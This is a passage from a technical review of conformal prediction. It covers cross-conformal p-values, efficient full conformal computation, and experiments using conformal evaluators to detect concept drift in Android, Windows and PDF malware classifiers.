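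Here $s_{i,k}$ and $s_k$ are the scores that the model for fold $k$ gives to example $i$ and to the new input. The result is close to the average of the separate p-values. In the earlier example, the three folds contained 0, 0 and 2 malicious apps that scored at least as high as the new one. Pooling within the malicious class gives 3/7, or 0.43, which passes the threshold of 0.40, so pooling accepts the prediction that the vote rejected. The pooled p-value also moves in steps of 1/7, while each fold's p-value in the CCE can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

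Vovk had no proof that pooled p-values are valid. His only evidence was plots from the email data, in which the error rates were close to the chosen levels. He also tried Fisher's method, a standard formula for combining independent p-values, but the results were badly miscalibrated because the folds depend heavily on each other.

Later work supplied guarantees, and a factor of 2 appears again. *Cross-conformal e-prediction* applies a result by Rüschendorf: the average of several p-values is certain to be valid only after doubling, however the p-values depend on each other. (*Cross-conformal e-prediction* (2020) itself proposes replacing p-values with e-values, another measure of evidence, which can be averaged without such a correction.) Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the examples are exchangeable and the folds are of equal size, the cross-conformal prediction set contains the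 true label with probability at least

$$1 - 2\alpha - 2(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1 - 1/K}{n/K + 1}.$$

With 1,000 examples, ten folds and $\alpha = 0.05$, the guaranteed coverage is about 88%, compared with 95% for a single split. A second bound is better when there are many folds.

The factor of 2 is usually too pessimistic. *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions* (2019) explains why using the example of unstable or randomised models, whose folds give partly independent p-values. Averaging these p-values pulls the result towards the middle of the range, so very small values become rarer than they should be. A familiar input is then less likely to fall below a strict threshold, and the undoubled p-values are conservative at significance levels up to 0.5. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proves that the promised coverage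 holds in the limit of large samples, under two mild assumptions. The dependence between folds makes it hard to prove the same for a finite dataset.

Pooling seems the more natural choice for an evaluator because it uses every calibration score and gives an analyst one credibility value to read. Computing that value requires a single predicted class, though, and the models for the different folds may predict different ones. Voting tests each classifier's prediction separately, but it doesn't settle which class to report when the accepted predictions differ.

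### A small comparison on Windows malware

TCE was too slow for the Android data, so Barbero and colleagues compared all four evaluators on a smaller problem. They used EMBER, a dataset of 47,888 harmless and 69,202 malicious Windows programs from 2017. The classifier was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. They trained and calibrated on a random 10% of the files from the first five months, the most TCE could handle with their resources. They tested on the remaining seven months.

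The table shows the area under the F1 score over time, scaled so that 1 means a perfect score in every month. The first row covers all predictions, with no evaluator rejecting any.

| F1 area under time | TCE | Approx-TCE | ICE | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Accepted predictions | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Rejected predictions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

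Barbero and colleagues conclude that the evaluators that need less computation perform as well as TCE, or nearly as well. The results for accepted predictions support this, and the match between TCE and approx-TCE is encouraging because boosted trees are less stable than a linear classifier. But these results come from one random sample of one dataset, so we can't tell whether a difference of 0.03 would appear again.

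ICE scored only 0.45 on all predictions because its split leaves less data for training the classifier than the other methods have, and only a tenth of the files were available. Its evaluator raised the score to 0.94 on accepted predictions, but a user still has to deal with the rejected ones. The table doesn't include rejection rates, so readers can't tell how many predictions each evaluator discarded to reach its score.

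The zeros in the last row are also less impressive than they look. An F1 score of 0 means the classifier had recognised none of the malware among the rejected predictions. Correct "harmless" verdicts don't count towards F1, so an evaluator could reject thousands of them and still get a 0. CCE's 0.21 means it also rejected some malware that the classifier had recognised, which may be part of what it took to get a perfect score on accepted predictions.

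### Changing how many folds must agree

Unlike the other evaluators, a CCE has a quorum, the number of folds that must accept a prediction. Users can change it at any time without refitting a classifier or searching for new thresholds. Barbero and colleagues suggest adjusting it when the consequences of errors change. For example, a company that fears missing an attack on its network might require more folds to agree, so that more doubtful cases go to an analyst.

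If all folds use the same threshold, the quorum determines which of their p-values has to pass it, from the largest for a quorum of one to the smallest for a unanimous vote.

Markov's inequality also gives a limit on false rejections for other quorums. If at least $q$ of $K$ folds must accept, a rejection requires at least $K - q + 1$ folds to reject, which happens with probability at most

$$\frac{K\tau}{K - q + 1}.$$

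For ten folds that each wrongly reject at most 5% of familiar inputs, the limits are as follows.

| Folds that must accept | Limit on false rejections |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 6 (majority) | 10% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 10 (unanimous) | 50% |

These are worst cases, but they show that a strict quorum weakens the guarantee considerably.

Barbero and colleagues varied how many folds had to agree to accept a prediction, using Android data that cover five years of drift. When they required more folds to agree, the evaluator rejected more predictions, including more correct ones. When they required all folds to agree, it eventually rejected every app, leaving no accepted predictions to calculate an F1 score from.

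The recommended way to tune the quorum is on the calibration set. But in a CCE with ten folds, nine of the ten classifiers have trained on any given calibration app, so they will probably accept it more readily than a new one. A realistic test of the quorum needs labelled apps that none of the classifiers has trained on.

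## Making full conformal p-values affordable

A conformal evaluator can fit all its models before deployment. Full conformal prediction has to refit with each new input included, so its total computation keeps growing as inputs arrive.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, 10 labels and 1,000 inputs to test, and one fit takes a second. Fitting the model once for each pair of input and label takes 10,000 fits, or 2.8 hours. Some nonconformity measures also leave each example out of the fit that scores it. Each pair then needs 10,001 fits, for a total of about 100 million, or 3.2 years. Leaving examples out can be worth the extra fits, because a flexible model trained on the new input adapts to whatever label the input is paired with, making wrong labels look less strange.

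Split conformal prediction fits the model only once. If it holds out 2,000 examples and sorts their scores once, a binary search finds the rank of a new score in at most 11 comparisons. Computing all 10,000 p-values then takes about 110,000 comparisons, which run in a fraction of a second, plus the time to run the model on 1,000 inputs. Label-conditional p-values work the same way, with one sorted list per class.

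### Learning and unlearning one example

Some models don't need refitting from scratch when one example changes. In *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi (2021) use this to compute exactly the same p-values as refitting would, in far less time. The model must be able to add an example quickly (incremental learning) and remove one quickly (decremental learning), because full conformal prediction with left-out scores adds the new input and removes the example it is scoring.

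Nearest neighbours are the easiest case. Let an example's score be the sum of its distances to the $k$ nearest others of its class. Before any new input arrives, the method computes this sum $s'_i$ for every training example and stores it with the largest of the $k$ distances, $\Delta_i$. A new input $x$ paired with that class can change the sum only by becoming one of the $k$ nearest:

$$s_i = \begin{cases} s'_i - \Delta_i + d(x_i, x) & \text{if } d(x_i, x) < \Delta_i \\ s'_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

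Suppose $k = 2$ and one class has four examples, at positions 1, 2, 4 and 7 on a line. The new input is at 9.

| Position | Two nearest distances | Stored score | Distance to new input | Updated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3, 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The new input's score is 2 + 5, or 7. No updated score is that high, so its p-value is 1/5. With the stored scores it would have been 2/5, because the example at 7 scored at least as high as the new input before the new input was counted as its neighbor.

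With 10,000 training examples, the preparation takes about 100 million distance calculations. Computing the 10,000 p-values then takes about 100 million fast updates, whereas the standard method takes about a trillion steps. The extra memory is negligible.

Cherubin and colleagues measured the speedup on artificial data with two classes and 100,000 training examples. One prediction took 0.63 seconds instead of roughly two hours. For 20,000 inputs, they estimate 2.2 hours of preparation and 3.3 hours of prediction, compared with 9.3 years for the standard method. At two hours per prediction, the standard method would take 4.6 years, so one of their figures is off by a factor of two. In tests that compute a p-value after every example in a stream, the same technique reduces the total work from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$.

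Cherubin and colleagues also ran nearest neighbours on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The fast full method took 7 hours 21 minutes to make its predictions, and the split method took 2 hours 29 minutes. The standard full method didn't finish a single prediction in 48 hours. For each image, the researchers added up all the p-values except the largest, a sum that should be small if the wrong digits fit badly. The sum averaged 0.00066 for the full method and 0.00098 for the split method. This difference is statistically significant but tiny, and the test contained only ordinary digits, so we can't tell from it which method is better at flagging unfamiliar inputs.

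The approach also works for kernel density estimates, where a new input adds one term to each sum, and for least-squares support vector machines, where a matrix formula updates the model. It helps much less with random forests, which train many decision trees on random samples of the data. Only the trees whose samples leave out the new input can be trained in advance. With 46,415 training examples, the approach cut the time for one prediction from 82 hours to 43.

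Neural networks are harder still. They learn from examples in sequence, so removing one exactly means redoing every step that came after.

### Estimating a refit instead of doing it

Adding one example to thousands usually moves a model only slightly, so a good estimate of the move may be enough. Abad, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions*, estimate it from a single fit. Let $\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples, and let $\ell(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$. At the minimum the average loss has no slope. A new example $\hat z$ adds a slope, given by the gradient $\nabla \ell(\hat z, \theta)$, and the parameters move until the curvature of the average loss cancels it. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes this curvature, so the new parameters are approximately

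$$\theta - \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat z, \theta).$$

Removing an example has the opposite sign. This correction is called an influence function.

We can check the estimate on Czuber's urn, where the model was an average. The first 19 counts average 16.53. With half the squared distance as the loss, $H$ is 1, and the estimated effect of adding 24 is $(24 - 16.53)/19$, or 0.39. The estimated new average is therefore 16.92, compared with a true value of 16.90, and the p-value is still 0.05.

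Abad and colleagues found that correcting each example's loss directly is more accurate than correcting the parameters. They start from the example's current loss, add the estimated effect of including the new input, and subtract the estimated effect of the example itself. For smooth, well-behaved losses, they derive an error bound that shrinks as $1/N$, but they assume without proof that the direct correction is never worse than the one made through the parameters. Their simulations support this assumption.

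In experiments with logistic regression on artificial data, the estimated p-values were on average within 0.001 of the exact ones at 600 training examples, which is less than the step of 1/601 between possible p-values. With 1,000 training examples and 100 test inputs, the exact method took about five days and the estimate took less than an hour.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

- **Large models.** The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries and takes up about 4 terabytes, and inverting it is slower still. Abad and colleagues used small networks and, in most experiments, compressed the images first.
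- **Models without a single clear minimum.** The derivation assumes that training found the only minimum, which is false for most neural networks. Weak regularisation, meaning little penalty on extreme parameters, also makes the estimate worse.
- **Very strange inputs.** A one-step estimate is most accurate for small changes. In the urn example, its error is proportional to the distance between the new number and the average. Abad and colleagues tested only familiar inputs, so their figures may be too optimistic for the inputs a drift detector is meant to catch.

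The estimate also loses the guarantee, because the old examples get a real fit and the new one gets only an approximate correction. In *Approximating full conformal prediction*, Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026) fitted linear models to 100 examples and raised the number of variables from 20 to 100, which made the fits increasingly unstable. One-step updates and other common shortcuts worked well at first, but near 100 variables their prediction sets contained the true value far less often than the promised 90%.

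### Jackknife+ and CV+

A compromise is to fit several models in advance, each without some of the training data. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) introduced two such methods for predicting numbers, CV+ and jackknife+. CV+ leaves out one fold at a time, and jackknife+ leaves out one example. Both have p-value versions that pool the ranks as cross-conformal prediction does. For each held-out example, the same model scores that example and the new input, and it has trained on neither. The plain jackknife and plain cross-validation instead score new inputs with one final model, as TCE and approx-TCE do.

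The number of fits no longer depends on the number of test inputs or candidate labels. With 10,000 training examples, jackknife+ needs 10,000 fits and CV+ with ten folds needs ten. But each test input must be run through all the fitted models, and *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) warns that this makes jackknife+ computationally demanding after deployment too. With 10,000 models, testing 1,000 inputs takes 10 million model runs.

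Jackknife+ also gives a weaker guarantee, limiting the false-alarm rate to $2\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain the proof as a tournament. With 100 exchangeable examples, including the new input, every pair plays a game. A model trained on the other 98 examples scores both players, and the higher score wins. At a threshold of 0.05, the new input is flagged if it wins at least 95 of its 99 games.

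At most nine of the 100 players can win 95 or more games. If one model scored every player, only the top five could, but each game has its own model, so A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Nine players can each reach 95 wins if they all beat the other 91 and split the 36 games among themselves evenly, for four more wins each. Ten players could average at most 90 + 4.5 = 94.5 wins, which is too few. The new input is equally likely to be any of the 100 players, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 9%, just under $2\alpha$.

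Such circular results should be rare when the models are similar. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that CV+ prediction sets typically contain the true value about as often as intended or more often. When Abad and colleagues allowed CV+ a 20% error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it made errors on 7% to 16% of 100 test images, depending on the model.

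This table compares the methods for 10,000 training examples, 10 labels and 1,000 inputs.

| Method | Fits | Models kept | Limit on false alarms at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with left-out scores | 100 million | none | 5% |
| Full, without them | 10,000 | none | 5% |
| Influence functions | 1 | 1, plus the Hessian and gradients | none proved |
| Jackknife+ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
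| CV+, ten folds | 10 | 10 | 10.2% |
| Split | 1 | 1 | 5% |

### Cheaper methods from 2025 and 2026

In *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, Cong and Liu (2026) estimate all the jackknife+ models from a single fit, using a one-step correction like the one above. They prove that the limit of $2\alpha$ still holds as the dataset grows, but only under assumptions that include normally distributed inputs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead repair the shortcuts with a tournament correction, which applies the approximation to both players in each game so that neither has an advantage. This restores the $2\alpha$ limit without further assumptions, but it generally multiplies the computation by the number of training examples.

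The largest speed-up for images comes from refitting only a small part of the model. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) keep a large pretrained network fixed and refit just the linear classifier on top of it. They estimate that full conformal prediction with ordinary training would take about 500 seconds per image on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A formula that updates the classifier for one added example reduces this to 0.33 seconds.

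They then save more time by discarding unlikely labels first. A fast split conformal test at the 0.5% level removes most labels, and the full method tests the rest. The two error rates add up, so a user who wants 5% overall runs the second stage at 4.5%. This takes about 30 milliseconds per image. The first stage could also help detect unfamiliar images, because it should remove every label for at most 0.5% of familiar ones.

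The two-stage procedure keeps its guarantee if the refits are exact, but the fast update differs slightly from an exact refit, so the guarantee doesn't cover using the two together. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu report that the differences are negligible. Across 11 datasets, with a 10% error rate, their full method gave a median set size of 1.9 labels, compared with 2.1 for a split method that used half the data for calibration. Its mean set size was slightly larger, 2.3 against 2.2, so its advantage is modest.

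Detecting unfamiliar inputs without labels takes less computation, because there are no candidate labels to try. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) shows that one fit can serve a whole batch of new inputs. The method pools the reference examples with all the new inputs and trains an outlier detector on them without marking which are which. Since the fit treats all of them alike, the p-values are valid. With 10,000 reference examples and 1,000 new inputs, this takes one fit instead of 1,000.

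The drawback is that any unfamiliar inputs in the batch also train the detector, which may learn to treat them as normal. Leaving out each example in turn prevents an input from influencing its own score, but requires fitting the detector 11,000 times. The other unfamiliar inputs remain in the training data, so a large group of similar ones could still make each other look normal.

### When refitting is worth the cost

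Split conformal prediction takes the least computation to produce p-values and has an exact guarantee, so whether to use another method depends on how much the held-out data would have improved the model. Lee and colleagues point out that a smaller training set and coarser p-values can both reduce the power to detect outliers.

With 10,000 examples, a user can hold out 2,000, get p-values in steps of 0.0005 and still train on 8,000. With 100 examples, holding out 20 leaves only 80 for training, and no p-value can fall below 0.048. The full method trains on all 100 and allows p-values as low as 0.0099.

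The benefit also depends on the model. Abad and colleagues compared their estimate of the full method with a split method that held out 20% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A three-layer network's prediction sets, averaged over error rates from 0 to 20%, contained 6.1 labels with the estimate and 6.6 with the split method. For logistic regression, which benefits less from extra data, both averages were about 7. Cong and Liu prove that the full, split and jackknife+ intervals become equivalent for one special linear model as the data grow.

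Users may be unable to refit a model that someone else trained. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that users can then calibrate the finished model on new examples of normal data, which doesn't reduce the data used to train it.

A large dataset can still have few examples of the class being tested. If a malware detector has 100,000 harmless apps but only 40 from a new family, holding out half of the family for calibration leaves 20 for training and makes the smallest possible p-value 1/21. A nearest-neighbour score with exact updates can use all 40 for both training and calibration, and comparing a new app with 40 others takes almost no computation.

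## What the drift experiments found

Conformal guarantees limit false alarms but not misses, so we need experiments to measure how much drift an evaluator catches. Most of the evidence comes from Transcend, its successor Transcendent, and later work that reused their data or methods.

### Transcend's case studies

In the Android case study, Jordaney trained a linear malware classifier on one collection of apps, Drebin, and tested it on 4,500 harmless and 4,500 malicious apps from another, Marvin.

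| | Malware caught | Malware missed | Harmless apps cleared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 1,610 | 2,890 | 4,498 | 2 |
| Accepted | 1,610 | 504 | 4,257 | 2 |
| Rejected | 0 | 2,386 | 241 | 0 |

Without an evaluator, the classifier caught 36% of the malware. With one, it caught 76% of the malware among the accepted predictions. The evaluator rejected 29% of all predictions, none of them correct detections, but it accepted 504 predictions that labeled malicious apps as harmless.

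Of the 2,627 rejected predictions, 91% were mistakes. That share depends heavily on how common malware is, and half of the test apps were malicious. The evaluator rejected 53% of the malicious apps and 5.4% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if only a tenth of the apps had been malicious, just over half of the rejected predictions would have been mistakes.

Jordaney then added the rejected apps to the training data with their correct labels and tested the retrained classifier on a fresh batch of Marvin apps, again 4,500 of each kind. It caught 94% of the malware, though false alarms rose from 2 to 87. Adding a random sample of Marvin apps might also have helped, since any of them would give the classifier examples from the new collection.

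In the Windows case study, samples from the Tracur malware family had low p-values for every family the classifier was trained on, while samples from those families each had a high p-value for only one family.

### New malware or just a different dataset?

Barbero and colleagues objected to the Android design because Drebin and Marvin are separate collections, so their apps can differ for reasons unrelated to malware changing over time. An evaluator might reject Marvin apps because of those differences rather than drift.

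They measured how far apart the collections were using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and has no upper limit. The divergence between the original study's training and test malware was 696.66. In their own data, which came from a single repository, the divergence between the training year and the later test periods averaged 189.55.

They conclude that the original drift was easier to spot than natural drift would be. This is plausible, but the divergence measures differences in feature frequency, not an evaluator's performance. A large change in features that the classifier ignores would raise the divergence without raising any prediction's nonconformity score. So the figures justify a new experiment, but they don't show how much the old one overstated Transcend's performance.

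### Four years of Android apps

For the new experiment, Barbero and colleagues sampled 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps from AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps. The apps date from January 2014 to December 2018, and about 10% are malicious.

The experiments followed the rules of Tesseract, a framework for testing malware classifiers fairly over time. Training samples must be older than test samples, all the samples in a test must come from the same time window, and the share of malware must be realistic (summarised in *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025). The Transcend study broke the last rule because malware made up half of its test apps.

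Barbero and colleagues used the apps from 2014 for training and calibration, then tested on each of the next 48 months without retraining. They again used Drebin's linear classifier. They set the evaluators' thresholds with the search described earlier, which maximised F1 on accepted calibration predictions while rejecting less than 15%.

The table shows the area under the monthly F1 score, where 1 would mean a perfect score throughout.

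| F1 area under time, 48 months | Approx-TCE | ICE | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions, no rejection | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| Accepted by credibility | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Accepted by credibility and confidence | 0.822 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
| Accepted by class probability | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |
| Rejected by credibility | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Rejected by class probability | 0.410 | 0.426 | 0.410 |

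Credibility made a large difference with every evaluator. With approx-TCE and ICE, F1 on accepted predictions stayed above 0.8 for two years, which Barbero and colleagues describe as doubling the model's lifespan. CCE did best on accepted predictions but also rejected some malware that the classifier had correctly detected.

Adding thresholds on confidence helped only the ICE, whose score rose from 0.762 to 0.887. Barbero and colleagues suggest that confidence restores some of the information an ICE loses by calibrating on a small part of the data. That may be right, but the table gives only one result per setting, and another split of the data might have produced a smaller gain or none.

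They also say that the classifier without an evaluator became worse than random in under a year. They presumably mean that its F1 score fell below 0.5, but when 10% of apps are malicious, as they are here, guessing by coin flip gives an F1 score of about 0.17.

The evaluators rejected a growing share of malware as the classifier got worse, while the share of harmless apps they rejected stayed fairly stable. Barbero and colleagues take this as support for their view that changes in malware cause most of the decline. A separate analysis of the same dataset reached a similar conclusion. It compared an ageing model with models that had seen some of the future data and found that harmless apps contributed very little to the drift, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026).

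### How many apps somebody has to check

Rejections began near the planned 20 apps a day but rose over the years, averaging 26.45 a day. This is still well below the estimated 80 a day that an average company can label.

The number is low partly because the dataset is small. It contains about 142 apps per day, so 26.45 rejections are nearly a fifth of them. McFadden and colleagues cite an estimate that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store. At the same rejection rate, 10,000 submissions would leave almost 1,900 rejected apps to deal with each day, far more than 80. A company that checks only a few hundred apps a day would not have this problem.

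Barbero and colleagues also tried the alternative setting, which minimizes rejections while keeping F1 at 0.8 or higher. Under this setting, an ICE's rejection rate stayed below 10% throughout the test years, but F1 on accepted predictions fell further as drift increased.

### What an F1 score of zero means

For approx-TCE and ICE, the F1 score on rejected predictions was 0 in every month of the four-year test period. Barbero and colleagues took this to mean that "all rejected elements would have been misclassified".

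The conclusion doesn't follow, because F1 ignores correctly cleared harmless apps. Suppose an evaluator rejects 100 predictions, divided as follows.

| | Classifier said "harmless" | Classifier said "malicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless app | 65 | 5 |
| Malicious app | 30 | 0 |

The classifier caught none of the 30 malicious apps, so the F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0}{2 \times 0 + 5 + 30} = 0.$$

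Yet 65 of the 100 rejected predictions were correct. Precision and recall are also 0 here, because the numerator of both is the number of malicious apps caught. Barbero and colleagues also report zeros for these two measures, but these zeros add no information about the harmless apps.

In Transcend's Android results, the evaluator did not reject any correct malware detections, so the F1 score of the rejected predictions was 0, although 241 of them were correct.

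Elsewhere, Barbero and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that all the rejected malware would have evaded the classifier, which a zero does support. This is a good result because the user lost no detections by using the evaluator.

Many of the rejected apps were harmless. Even if all 26,387 malicious apps in the dataset had arrived during the four test years, that would be only 18 a day. The evaluators rejected about 26 a day, so at least 8 of these must have been harmless. For the stronger conclusion to hold, the classifier would have to have wrongly flagged every one of these harmless apps as malicious, which would mean more than 12,000 false alarms in total.

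This is very unlikely because, if harmless apps haven't drifted, about 10% of them will fall below a threshold of 0.10 for "harmless", and the classifier would have cleared most of these correctly. The monthly share of rejected harmless apps is stable, as one would expect from this.

The high F1 scores for accepted predictions also leave out the harmless apps that were rejected, so readers need the rejection rate for those apps to interpret the scores.

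### Why credibility did better than class probabilities

Using class probabilities to reject predictions barely helped in the Android experiment. With approx-TCE, probability thresholds gave an F1 area of 0.531, compared with 0.829 for credibility thresholds. With the ICE, the rejected predictions were better than the accepted ones. Barbero and colleagues conclude that p-values add enough statistical support to justify the extra computation.

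But the two methods use nearly the same information. The classifier draws a boundary between harmless and malicious apps. An app's nonconformity score, which measures how strange it is, rises as the app gets closer to this boundary, while a probability derived from the classifier falls. Among apps that a single classifier calls malicious, credibility and probability therefore rank the apps in the same order, apart from ties. Any credibility threshold has a corresponding probability threshold that accepts practically the same apps.

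So a better ranking within each class can't explain the gap, at least for approx-TCE and ICE, which use one classifier on new inputs. The threshold search may explain it. Random search draws thresholds evenly between 0 and 1, which works well for credibility because the p-values of familiar inputs are spread over that range. Probabilities often cluster near 1, where few random thresholds land. The experiments with probabilities also had slightly lower scores before any rejection (0.456 instead of 0.480 for approx-TCE), so the two sets of experiments differed in some other way too.

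If this explanation is right, p-values were useful because they put each class on a scale where thresholds are easy to find. That is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that credibility can be used to detect drift that the classifier's output doesn't reveal.

### Other methods and other kinds of malware

Barbero and colleagues compared Transcendent with two earlier methods on the first two test years. One was CP-Reject, a conformal method, which they set to reject 15% of each month's apps. Its F1 scores were similar for accepted, rejected and all predictions, so it failed to separate good predictions from bad on these apps.

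The other was DroidEvolver, a detector that combines five linear models and updates them as new apps arrive. For each model, it compares a new app with a small store of earlier apps from the same class and computes the share with higher decision scores. This share closely resembles credibility. When it falls outside a preset range, DroidEvolver excludes that model's vote and updates the model, using the combined prediction of the others as the label.

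DroidEvolver's performance was mediocre but stable until the last four months, when it deteriorated. Barbero and colleagues attribute the decline to the system learning from its own predictions, since wrong labels make the models worse, which leads to more wrong labels. In every test period it also rejected more correct predictions than it kept. They suspect this was because its store of earlier apps was too small to represent the whole population. A good p-value also needs representative reference examples, so conformal evaluators with small calibration sets could have the same problem.

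They also tested an ICE on two other kinds of files:

- **Windows programs.** The data were the EMBER programs from 2017, this time without the subsampling needed for TCE. About 59% were malicious. An ICE using credibility again did better than class probabilities, which rejected many correct predictions. In the sixth month a wave of unfamiliar malware arrived, and the evaluator rejected more programs without making additional errors.
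- **PDF files.** This dataset had 181,792 harmless and 7,163 malicious files from five weeks in 2012. Its features were designed to resist drift, so it tests whether an evaluator is still useful when little changes. The evaluator raised F1 on accepted predictions to 1.0. Class probabilities worked much better than they had on Android apps, though they rejected too few mistakes.

CP-Reject did poorly on the Windows programs but much better on the PDF files. This fits the explanation that CP-Reject failed on Android because drift broke exchangeability. But the datasets also differ in other ways, such as how hard the files are to classify, so the pattern is only suggestive. Transcendent did better than CP-Reject on both datasets.

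### A later test on newer malware

The most informative follow-up is *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025). The team proposes AURORA, a set of measurements for checking whether, as malware changes, a classifier's confidence still identifies its mistakes. Cavallaro also co-wrote the Transcend and Transcendent papers, so the team isn't independent of that earlier work.

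They used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024 and reported results for the last 30 months. Unlike Barbero and colleagues, they retrained every classifier each month with 400 newly labelled apps. They tested ICE and CCE with two classifiers, Drebin and a small neural network called DeepDrebin, and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

They replaced Transcendent's thresholds with a simpler rule that needs no labels. At the start of each month, they set one threshold at the level that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. The experiment therefore tests credibility as a score, but not the complete Transcendent system.

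The table's last column is the share of each month's mistakes found among that month's 400 least certain predictions. Choosing 400 apps at random would find 11.7% of the mistakes.

| | F1, all predictions | F1, accepted predictions | Mistakes among the 400 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, own confidence | 30.4% | 23.1% | 29.7% |
| Drebin with ICE | 31.5% | 37.5% | 27.2% |
| Drebin with CCE | 32.2% | 38.2% | 27.2% |
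| DeepDrebin, own confidence | 38.5% | 31.1% | 30.3% |
| DeepDrebin with ICE | 37.7% | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| DeepDrebin with CCE | 38.4% | 45.4% | 26.7% |

Rejecting uncertain predictions lowered F1 for most of the methods in the study, including both classifiers when they used their own confidence. The four conformal versions gained 6 to 7 percentage points, more than any other method. They also gained about 4 to 6 points when the threshold stayed fixed for the whole period.

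Yet the conformal versions found slightly fewer mistakes. Herzog and colleagues reconcile the two results: a score that mostly flags "malicious" verdicts can remove many mistakes and still lower F1, because it also removes correct detections, which a score that flags only "harmless" verdicts can't do.

Credibility compares each app with its predicted class, which changes how the rejections split between the two verdicts. This probably explains much of the gain, although the conformal versions also chose different apps to label for retraining, so their classifiers differed from the plain ones.

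Every method's F1 score fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month, and the conformal versions declined about as fast as the classifiers they used. Credibility also became less useful for spotting mistakes, and did so faster than the classifiers' own confidence. For DeepDrebin with CCE, a wrong prediction had lower credibility than a correct one 71% of the time in the first six months and 61% in the last six, where 50% would be chance. With DeepDrebin's own confidence, the figure fell only from 72% to 65%.

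No method placed more than about 31% of a month's mistakes among its 400 least certain predictions, so an analyst who checked only those 400 apps would have missed most of the mistakes.

The advantage of credibility also depended on the data. Herzog and colleagues repeated the test on the Transcendent dataset with 400 new labels a month. DeepDrebin gained 4.5 points from rejecting predictions by its own confidence and 3.7 to 4.0 points from the conformal versions.

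### Rejecting predictions or retraining the classifier

Barbero and colleagues never retrained their classifier during the four test years. This isolates the effect of rejection, but most people would retrain a malware detector over that time. McFadden and colleagues provide a comparison on the same dataset. Their system, DRMD, is a neural network that learns by reward and penalty to label an app "harmless" or "malicious" or to reject it. They discuss conformal evaluation but don't test it, and their conventional classifiers reject apps based on ordinary uncertainty instead.

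Their results for the best conventional classifier in each setting, using Drebin's features, show how far retraining alone can go:

| Monthly action | F1 area under time |
|---|---|
| None | 0.527 |
| Reject the 400 least certain apps | 0.501 |
| Label 50 apps and retrain | 0.695 |
| Label 400 apps and retrain | 0.816 |

Rejecting apps by ordinary uncertainty did not help, much as class probabilities did not help in Barbero and colleagues' experiment. Labelling 50 apps a month helped a lot. Herzog and colleagues found similar performance on this dataset, with Drebin's F1 score averaging 0.708 with 50 new labels a month.

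Transcendent's accepted predictions had higher scores, up to 0.950 for credibility alone, but those scores cover only part of the stream, while the scores with retraining cover every app. Transcendent's evaluators rejected about 800 apps a month, and someone still had to decide what to do with them. If analysts are going to label the rejected apps anyway, it makes sense to train on them too, as Jordaney did.

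DRMD's own learned rejections had a modest effect. When it could reject apps but did not retrain, it rejected about 237 a month and its F1 area rose from 0.580 to 0.608. This is weak evidence about conformal evaluation, because the classifiers, training methods and numbers of rejections all differ.

### Work from 2026 and results outside malware

Kalný and colleagues used Transcendent to detect whether a whole period of data had changed, rather than to decide whether to trust individual predictions. They trained small decision trees on successive periods of Windows malware data, measured how much the trees' rules changed, and checked whether larger changes went with a loss of accuracy. Transcendent was one of two methods they compared with this approach. Across pairs drawn from six malware families, no method was best every time.

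Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, build conformal evaluation into a system that ranks suspicious files for investigators. Files that the evaluator rejects get a warning flag but keep their place in the ranking. They also plan to test whether the system gives the early warning that Transcend originally promised. They will measure how many weeks pass between a serious drop in performance and an alarm, and compare this with waiting for measured performance to fall, at the same rate of false alarms. High F1 on accepted predictions doesn't show that the warning comes early, because an evaluator may reject the right files without anyone learning early that the model needs retraining.

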